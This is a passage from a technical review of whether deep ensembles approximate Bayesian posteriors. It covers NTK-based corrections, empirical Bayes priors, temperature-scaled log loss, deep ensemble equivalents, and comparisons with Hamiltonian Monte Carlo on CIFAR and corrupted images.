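D'Angelo and Fortuin's six repulsive methods made small and inconsistent gains over plain ensembles. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, their accuracies ranged from 91.19% to 91.31%, compared with 91.12% for a plain ensemble. Their best log loss was 0.124, compared with 0.129 for the plain ensemble.

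On CIFAR-10, repulsion between weights raised accuracy from 85.55% to as much as 85.90%, but repulsion between outputs lowered it to about 84.8%. This contradicts D'Angelo and Fortuin's statement that all their methods were more accurate than plain ensembles. The plain ensemble was best at separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers when the measure was the entropy of the predictions, while repulsion between outputs was best when the measure was disagreement between members.

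Wild and colleagues compared log loss on eight regression datasets. The plain ensemble was best on three, the noisy ensemble on three, and the ensemble with both noise and repulsion on two. Some differences were large. On Protein, the plain ensemble scored 11.22 and the other two scored above 43. On Wine, the ensemble with both noise and repulsion scored 7.13 and the plain ensemble scored 14.65.

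They attribute this to an ensemble having far fewer members than the loss has local minima. Their example had 20 members on a one-dimensional loss with 2,000 minima. All three methods started from the same points and ended in the same minima, and 16 of the 20 members shared their minimum with no other member. Noise moved each member within its basin but not into another, and members in different basins were too far apart to repel each other much. The guarantees hold only with unlimited training time and, for the repulsive methods, unlimited members, so they give little reason to expect better predictions from an ensemble of five.

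McAfee and Barnes point out in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* that, because log loss is convex, the loss of a plain ensemble of any size is never higher than the average loss of its members. If two networks give the correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their log losses average 0.65, while the ensemble's probability of 0.6 has a log loss of 0.51. This guarantee doesn't involve the posterior, so an ensemble can improve on its members' average loss even if its weights are far from the posterior's.

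### Infinitely wide networks

A Bayesian interpretation faces another obstacle besides unequal basins. Lee and colleagues showed that even in networks with infinitely wide layers, where training on squared error reliably fits all the data, the members of a standard ensemble are not draws from a Gaussian-process posterior. Lakshminarayanan had introduced deep ensembles as non-Bayesian. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) builds on Lee and colleagues' result and shows what one could add to make the ensembles Bayesian in this setting.

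A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the outputs at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel gives the covariance between the outputs at two inputs. Infinitely wide networks with random weights follow such a process, with a kernel $K$. Training depends on a different kernel, the neural tangent kernel $\Theta$, which measures how much a training step that changes the output at one input also changes it at another. With one training input $x_1$ and target $y$, a network that starts as the function $f_0$ ends up predicting

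$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \frac{\Theta(x,x_1)}{\Theta(x_1,x_1)}\left(y - f_0(x_1)\right)$$

Bayesian updating from the prior $K$ would use $K$ in the fraction instead. For a numerical example, let $K$ have variance 1 at both inputs and covariance 0.5, and let $\Theta$ have variance 2 at both and covariance 0.6. The predictions at $x$ are then:

| Method | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior with prior kernel $K$ | $0.5y$ | 0.75 |
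| Standard ensemble | $0.3y$ | 0.79 |
| Posterior with prior kernel $\Theta$ | $0.3y$ | 1.82 |

The ensemble's mean matches that of one of the two posteriors, but its variance matches neither. No other fixed prior would give a posterior that matches the ensemble for every training set. The prior's kernel would have to be proportional to $\Theta$ to give the right means, but the functions have kernel $K$ before training.

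Bobby He and colleagues trace the mismatch to the earlier layers. $K$ equals the final layer's contribution to $\Theta$, so the starting functions lack the variance that corresponds to the layers before it. Training only the final layer would give an exact posterior with kernel $K$, but the earlier layers would then keep their random initial weights.

Their solution is to add a fixed random function $\delta(x)$ to each member. To construct it, they draw a second set of random weights, set its final layer to zero and call the result $w^*$. With $w_0$ as the member's starting weights,

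$$\delta(x) = \nabla_w f(x,w_0)\cdot w^*$$

This function supplies the missing variance, so $f_0+\delta$ is a draw from the Gaussian process with kernel $\Theta$. Training changes $f$ but not $\delta$. The network learns to compensate for $\delta$ at the training points. Away from those points, the members' predictions differ more because each member has a different $\delta$. After training, each member is an exact draw from the posterior with kernel $\Theta$. In the numerical example, the ensemble's variance rises from 0.79 to 1.82.

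He and colleagues proved that, in this limit, the modified ensemble is always at least as uncertain as the standard one. They do not claim that greater uncertainty is always better, because real models are misspecified, but they expect it to help when test data differ from training data. In their experiments with finite networks, the modified ensemble outperformed standard ensembles in several such settings. The exact result requires infinite width and squared error. For noisy observations, it also requires adding noise to the training targets and penalising movement away from the starting weights. Ordinary classifiers have layers of finite width and train on log loss, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

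*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) restated the negative result and connected it to a method that needs less computation. Random network distillation trains one network to copy another that has fixed random weights, and treats large copying errors as a sign of unfamiliar inputs. At infinite width, half the average squared error over $K$ outputs has the same distribution as the variance of an ensemble of $K+1$ networks. Zanger and colleagues also designed a different target network to make the errors match a Bayesian posterior. As with He and colleagues' method, the Bayesian interpretation requires a change to the standard procedure.

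### A prior learned from the data

Empirical Bayes methods use the training data to choose the prior. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues choose the prior $\pi$ that maximises the marginal likelihood, which is the average likelihood of the data under the prior:

$$p_\pi(D) = \int p(D|w)\,\pi(w)\,dw$$

An average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged. If $c$ is the highest likelihood that any setting of the weights achieves, the marginal likelihood is at most $c$, and it reaches $c$ only if the prior puts all its mass on settings that achieve it. Suppose every member of an ensemble does. Equal point masses on the members are then an optimal prior, and Bayes' rule gives each member the posterior weight

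$$\frac{\frac{1}{M}\,c}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{1}{M}\,c} = \frac{1}{M}$$

The weights have not changed, so the posterior equals the prior, and the ensemble's prediction is the exact Bayesian average.

The proof is correct, but its conclusion is weak. The theorem also holds for a single maximum-likelihood network, since a prior with all its mass on that network is optimal and Bayes' rule leaves it unchanged. Wilson had called this ordinary training "not at all Bayesian". The theorem does not single out equal weights either, because it also holds for two maximum-likelihood networks with weights of 0.99 and 0.01. It therefore cannot explain why an ensemble estimates uncertainty better than one network.

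Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They note that many priors are optimal and that their result does not identify which would give the best uncertainty estimates. They also concede that these priors could be called too strong because they "trivialize Bayesian inference". Here the prior is chosen using the data, and applying Bayes' rule then leaves it unchanged, whereas in ordinary Bayesian learning the data change the prior into a different posterior.

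Real ensembles may not meet the theorem's conditions. Weight decay lowers the likelihood to keep the weights small, and early stopping ends training before the maximum. For a classifier that labels every training example correctly, the likelihood may have no maximum, because scaling up the final layer always raises it. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues assume that a maximum exists, as it does if the weights are bounded.

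The members' likelihoods would also have to be exactly equal. As the earlier calculation about equal weights showed, even a tiny difference in average log loss can leave one network with almost no posterior weight.

This result is compatible with that of Wild and colleagues because the two papers ask different questions. Wild and colleagues fix the prior before seeing the data and ask whether the ensemble approaches the resulting posterior. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues ask whether any prior makes the ensemble exact, and allow that prior to depend on the data. Allowing this would also make the standard ensemble exact in the infinite-width example. A prior with variance 2 at the training input, variance 0.97 at the test input and covariance 0.6 gives a posterior with exactly the ensemble's mean of $0.3y$ and variance of 0.79. But in general such a prior would have to change whenever the training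 inputs did.

The empirical Bayes interpretation of deep ensembles has motivated a new method. *Last Layer Empirical Bayes* (2025) describes the ensemble's implied prior as "extremely strong" and proposes learning a somewhat weaker one for the last layer. The learned prior concentrates near the maximum-likelihood solutions but cannot collapse onto single points, so it should represent a wider variety of networks than an ensemble does.

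### Descriptions since late 2025

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, sought a justification for deep ensembles that does not treat the members as posterior samples. They measured epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data would reduce, by how much knowing the right weights would reduce uncertainty about the answer. They proved that retraining a model on randomly reweighted copies of the data gives an estimate of this Bayesian quantity that becomes accurate as the dataset grows.

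With neural networks, the retrained models differ both because the data weights changed and because training is random. A deep ensemble captures only the randomness of training, which was usually the larger source of variation in Jain and Bates's experiments. But their theorem assumes a correct model with a single identifiable solution. If training always found that solution, all members of the ensemble would be identical, so the ensemble would show no epistemic uncertainty. The link between ensembles and the Bayesian quantity therefore depends on the experiments, not the theorem.

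Many applied papers use the Bayesian interpretation without these qualifications. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), which tests methods on optical pulse measurements, calls deep ensembles heuristic but says one can think of each member as a posterior sample. *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) lists deep ensembles under Bayesian neural networks. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, more cautiously describes ensembles as "approximating Bayesian diversity through multiple deterministic predictors".

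*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* calls a plain set of networks a "deep ensemble" and reserves "Bayesian deep ensemble" for the version with a sampler started from each member.

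## How deep ensembles compare with Bayesian methods in experiments

Most experiments comparing deep ensembles with Bayesian methods measure which method predicts better. A few measure which method's predictions are closer to the exact Bayesian average, using long runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) as the reference. Deep ensembles do well on both measures, but the measures can conflict. On corrupted images, for example, HMC predicts worse than a deep ensemble.

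### Making scores comparable

Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, argued that many common scores cannot rank methods fairly. Part of the problem is a setting called the temperature. A classifier computes a raw score $z_c$ for each class $c$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(y=c|x) = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

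The temperature $T$ is usually 1. Raising it moves the probabilities closer together but never changes which class is most probable. Temperature scaling sets $T$ to the value that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data, which corrects general overconfidence with very little computation.

Without temperature scaling, log loss can favour the wrong method. Suppose two networks each choose between two answers. The first is always 98.2% confident and is right 88% of the time. The second is always 86% confident and is right 86% of the time. Their log losses are 0.50 and 0.40, so the less accurate network looks better. Scaling with $T=2$ lowers the first network's confidence to 88% and its log loss to 0.37, below the second network's 0.40.

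Ashukha and colleagues therefore compared methods by log loss at the best temperature. They tuned $T$ on half of the test set, measured log loss on the other half, and averaged over repeated random splits. On CIFAR-10, a single ordinary network then scored close to variational inference, dropout and the Laplace approximation for three of the four network designs. Much of the apparent advantage of those Bayesian methods came from correcting overconfidence, which tuning the temperature of a single network could also do.

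Calibration error is a less reliable score. To compute it, researchers group predictions by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. A useless classifier can have no calibration error, for example if it gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 10%. Estimates of calibration error are also biased, and the bias can differ between models. Ashukha and colleagues tried a refined version and found that the ranking of methods depended on the number of groups and on a cut-off for small probabilities.

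### The deep ensemble equivalent

To put different methods on one scale, Ashukha and colleagues asked how large a deep ensemble has to be to match each of them. Let $L_m(k)$ be the log loss, at the best temperature, of method $m$ when it averages $k$ predictions, and let $L_{DE}(l)$ be that of a deep ensemble of $l$ networks. The deep ensemble equivalent is

$$\mathrm{DEE}_m(k) = \min\{\,l \ge 1 : L_{DE}(l) \le L_m(k)\,\}$$

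If 100 samples from a method score 5, they predict as well as an ensemble of five separately trained networks. Scores can be fractional because they are interpolated between whole ensemble sizes. The score cannot fall below 1, so a method that does worse than a single network gets the same score as one that matches it.

For the ensembles, they trained 1,024 networks of four designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 50 on ImageNet. The table gives scores for 100 samples on the CIFAR datasets and 50 samples on ImageNet. The CIFAR scores are ranges over the designs tested.

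| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensembles | 17.2–100 | 6.2–26.8 | 4.2 |
| Cyclical Langevin sampling | 4.1–10.5 | 12.2–28.2 | not tested |
| Fast geometric ensembles | 2.9–5.8 | 4.7–9.5 | 1.5 |
| SWAG | 2.0–4.6 | 3.6–6.0 | not tested |
| Variational inference | 1.3–2.6 | 1.5–2.4 | 1.2 |
| Laplace approximation | 1.2–1.6 | 1.1–1.5 | 1.0 |
| MC-dropout | 1.1–1.4 | 1.1–1.5 | not tested |

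The methods fall into three groups. Snapshot ensembles and cyclical Langevin sampling did best. Both repeatedly raise the learning rate during one long run so that the network leaves its current solution and settles into another. Fast geometric ensembles and SWAG, which collect many settings of the weights from the area around one solution, came next. Variational inference, the Laplace approximation and dropout, which add randomness to a single network, came last. Even with 100 samples, they performed worse than an ensemble of three separately trained networks.

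This grouping does not match the division between Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods. Cyclical Langevin sampling, which has a Bayesian derivation, and snapshot ensembles, which do not, both beat variational inference by a wide margin. Ashukha and colleagues concluded that exploring different solutions is crucial for good predictions, which agrees with Fort and colleagues' finding that separate training runs learn more varied functions.

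The scores also depend on training choices. Ashukha and colleagues mostly reused the settings from each method's original paper, which may not have been the best ones. On one network design for CIFAR-10, about 70 snapshots matched a deep ensemble of 100 separately trained networks. The researchers took this as a sign that the networks in the deep ensemble had not trained for long enough.

Deep ensembles are also less dominant when training time is limited. On the CIFAR datasets, the methods that save several networks from one training run matched deep ensembles with a fifth to a half as much training. But they had to store many more networks, and prediction could take up to 25 times as much computation. With some settings, they didn't reduce training at all.

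Ashukha and colleagues used only test images similar to the training images. Ovadia and colleagues had already examined data that differ from the training set in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), which Lakshminarayanan co-wrote. Ashukha and colleagues report that the two studies agree on data similar to the training set, where small deep ensembles beat methods that add randomness to one network. These results do not measure how close any of the methods comes to a Bayesian posterior.

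### Matching an ensemble with one network

A single network can match the uncertainty score of a small ensemble. Ashukha and colleagues averaged one ImageNet network's predictions over 50 random crops of each photograph. At the best temperature, the averaged predictions had a log loss of 0.805, the same as an ensemble of ten networks that each saw only the standard central crop. The single network needed five times as many prediction passes but only a tenth of the training. Random crops also helped ensembles, and 50 networks with random crops reached 0.739.

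*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) found that one larger network can match an ensemble's uncertainty estimates if it is equally accurate. Ashukha and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because accuracy and log-likelihood at the best temperature correlated above 0.95 across their methods. An ensemble's better uncertainty score may therefore come largely from its better accuracy.

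This weakens one argument for the Bayesian interpretation. If a single setting of the weights can get the same score, the score is not evidence that the ensemble has captured uncertainty about the weights. Like the 2017 results, the score is not evidence against the interpretation either.

### Measuring the distance from HMC

Izmailov and colleagues, including Wilson, compared the predictions directly in 2021. They ran HMC on a 20-layer network with 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, using 512 of Google's TPU processors. Three chains gave 720 draws in total and took computation equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the training data. The researchers then measured how closely the predictions of less compute-intensive methods matched those of HMC.

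Agreement is the share of test images for which a method and HMC choose the same class. Total variation also takes the probabilities into account. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, averaged over the images. For example, forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 differ from forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 by 0.1. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation |
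|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Langevin sampling | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Langevin sampling with momentum and cycles | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |

The HMC row compares one chain with the other two, so it shows how closely separate HMC runs agree. The ensemble's agreement is 2.5 percentage points lower than that, and variational inference's is 5.3 points lower. This supports Wilson and Izmailov's claim that ensembles can approximate the Bayesian average better than a method generally considered Bayesian.

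The comparison with HMC does not show that ensembles are better than Bayesian methods in general. The ensemble and the basic Langevin sampler were about equally close to HMC, and the more advanced sampler was closer. Izmailov and colleagues write that ensembles beat the basic sampler on total variation, but their table shows the ensemble doing slightly worse, at 0.115 against 0.110. The variational method also used only one Gaussian, while the ensemble used 50 training runs. A reviewer had already criticised this imbalance in the toy regression.

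The ensemble also chose a different class from HMC on 8.5% of the test images, and its predictions were generally more confident. HMC was more accurate and had a better log loss than ensembles on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of film reviews. A closer approximation to the posterior could therefore still have improved on the ensemble when the test data resembled the training data.

None of these networks were trained with data augmentation, the random flips and crops usually applied to training images. Izmailov and colleagues left it out because randomly altered examples do not give a well-defined likelihood. The ensembles in the comparison were therefore less accurate than ensembles of the same design normally are.

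### A second comparison and doubts about the reference

In *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022) tested their own ensembles against the published HMC draws, using the same network design. Their plain ensembles of 50 networks agreed with HMC on 92.5% of CIFAR-10 images, close to the earlier figure, but on only 71.4% of CIFAR-100 images. How closely a method matches the Bayesian average can therefore vary a lot between datasets, even with the same kind of network.

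They also trained ensembles with dropout and kept it on for prediction, using one random pass per network so that prediction took the same amount of compute. Agreement with HMC rose to 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and 77.2% on CIFAR-100. But they had tuned the dropout rate to match the HMC results, which gave these ensembles an advantage. On a small two-class problem, dropout ensembles did worse than plain ones, which agreed with HMC on 98% to 99% of inputs in the training region. MultiSWA, which Wilson and Izmailov had proposed as an improvement, was no closer to HMC than plain ensembles on the CIFAR test sets.

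All these figures measure distance from a finite HMC run, which may have missed part of the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that no test can rule this out. In *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sheinkman and Wade (2025) fitted networks to 500 noisy points on a curve. They found that HMC predicted the curve more accurately than variational inference but was more overconfident, especially in wide networks, and they suggest that the chains may not have explored the posterior well. If that also happened on CIFAR-10, a method that disagreed with HMC could have been closer to the true Bayesian average than it seemed.

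### Corrupted images

Izmailov and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on images corrupted in one of 16 ways, at five intensities. Average accuracy was 77.0% for the deep ensemble, 71.0% for a single network and 70.9% for HMC. At high intensities, even the single network did better than HMC.

Among the methods that need less computation, the sampler with momentum and cycles agreed with HMC more often than basic Langevin sampling did (80.9% versus 78.0%) but was less accurate (76.4% versus 78.8%). Balabanov and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added dropout to their ensembles. Agreement with HMC on the corrupted images rose from 79.8% to 83.1%, while accuracy fell from 78.5% to 76.3%.

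Given these results, MultiSWAG's lead over deep ensembles on corrupted images may be a good reason to use it, but does not show that it is closer to the posterior. Some of the robustness of plain ensembles also seems to come from how they differ from the Bayesian average.

The poor performance of HMC applies to a particular posterior, not to every form of Bayesian averaging. That posterior depends on the prior and on the assumption that the test data resemble the training data. Izmailov and colleagues found that sharpening the posterior, so that it puts more weight on its densest regions, improved robustness considerably. But the sharpened distribution is not the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for the original model.

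### Varied functions in one connected region

Wilson and Izmailov's sum over basins assumes that predictions vary little within each basin. Results from Izmailov and colleagues complicate this assumption, because a single HMC chain sampled varied functions even though it was very unlikely to jump between isolated regions.

They checked this with a diagnostic that compares how much predictions vary across several chains with how much they vary within one. A value near 1 means one chain's predictions vary about as much as those of several. The value was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews. With the same total amount of computation, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one. The diagnostic was very high for some individual weights, however, so the chains had not explored the same regions of weight space.

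Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the posterior contains connected regions that each include many different functions. If so, a sum over basins can approximate the posterior poorly. Several ensemble members might lie in the same connected region and still represent different parts of the posterior. The quality of the ensemble's approximation would then depend on whether training spreads the members across the region in proportion to posterior probability.

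Separate training runs can reach useful functions that a single Gaussian misses, but a long sampling run from one starting point can reach many of them too. Variational inference with a single Gaussian may therefore do badly because the Gaussian cannot follow the shape of a curved region, not because those functions lie in isolated basins.

### Adding uncertainty around each member

Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, tested whether adding local uncertainty around each member, as MultiSWAG does, improves a deep ensemble. The tasks were classifying images, classifying sentiment and predicting a molecule's energy. For each combination of dataset and network design, they trained 30 networks and built ensembles of 2 to 20. They compared ensembles of plain networks with ensembles that used one of three local approximations around each member: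 SWAG, a Laplace approximation for the last layer, or a more flexible version of it.

The table gives each method's average rank by log loss on familiar data, where 1 is best. SWA uses only the centre of the SWAG Gaussian, so it adds no local uncertainty.

| Type of member | 1 member | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| SWA | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
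| SWAG | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Flexible last-layer Laplace | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

Local uncertainty helped single networks and small ensembles, but plain ensembles ranked best once they had ten members. On CIFAR-100, one SWAG model had a log loss of 0.960, against 1.022 for one plain network. With 20 members, the plain ensemble had the lower loss, 0.755 against 0.772. However, some ensembles with local uncertainty did slightly better than plain ones on the molecular data, and dropout ensembles did better on both the molecular and the sentiment data. Jordahn and colleagues thought that dropout's effect on training might explain its advantage.

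This does not show that a large ensemble is already close to the posterior, because the local approximations are crude and Jordahn and colleagues did not compare any method with HMC. They also tuned each Bayesian network on its own. Averaging well-calibrated models can produce underconfident predictions, because disagreement between the models lowers confidence further. Shrinking the Gaussians after training improved the log loss in almost every case they tried, which fits this explanation.

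Ashukha and colleagues' point about temperature also applies here, because Jordahn and colleagues compared log losses without temperature scaling. Scaling might have reduced or reversed such small differences. On CIFAR-100, the 20 SWAG models had a worse log loss than the 20 plain networks but were slightly more accurate, at 79.4% against 79.2%.

They also tested whether unequal weights would improve the ensembles. For one network design on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the weights that gave the best predictions on held-out data were almost exactly equal, so equal weighting lost little accuracy. But Yao and colleagues' example with two clusters had shown that the weights that predict best can differ from the posterior weights.

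The ensembles were also tested on telling familiar inputs apart from those of another dataset, for instance CIFAR images from photographs of house numbers. Even with 10 or 20 members, ensembles with the best local approximation of uncertainty did this slightly better than plain ensembles, but their log loss on familiar data was usually worse. The best approximation depended on the dataset and the network.

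Izmailov and colleagues found a similar advantage for HMC in detecting images from another dataset. They scored each method by the probability that it is less confident about a randomly chosen unfamiliar image than about a familiar one. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, HMC scored 0.857 and the deep ensemble 0.853 when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, and 0.881 and 0.853 when they showed house numbers. However, HMC was worse than the ensemble at classifying corrupted versions of familiar images.
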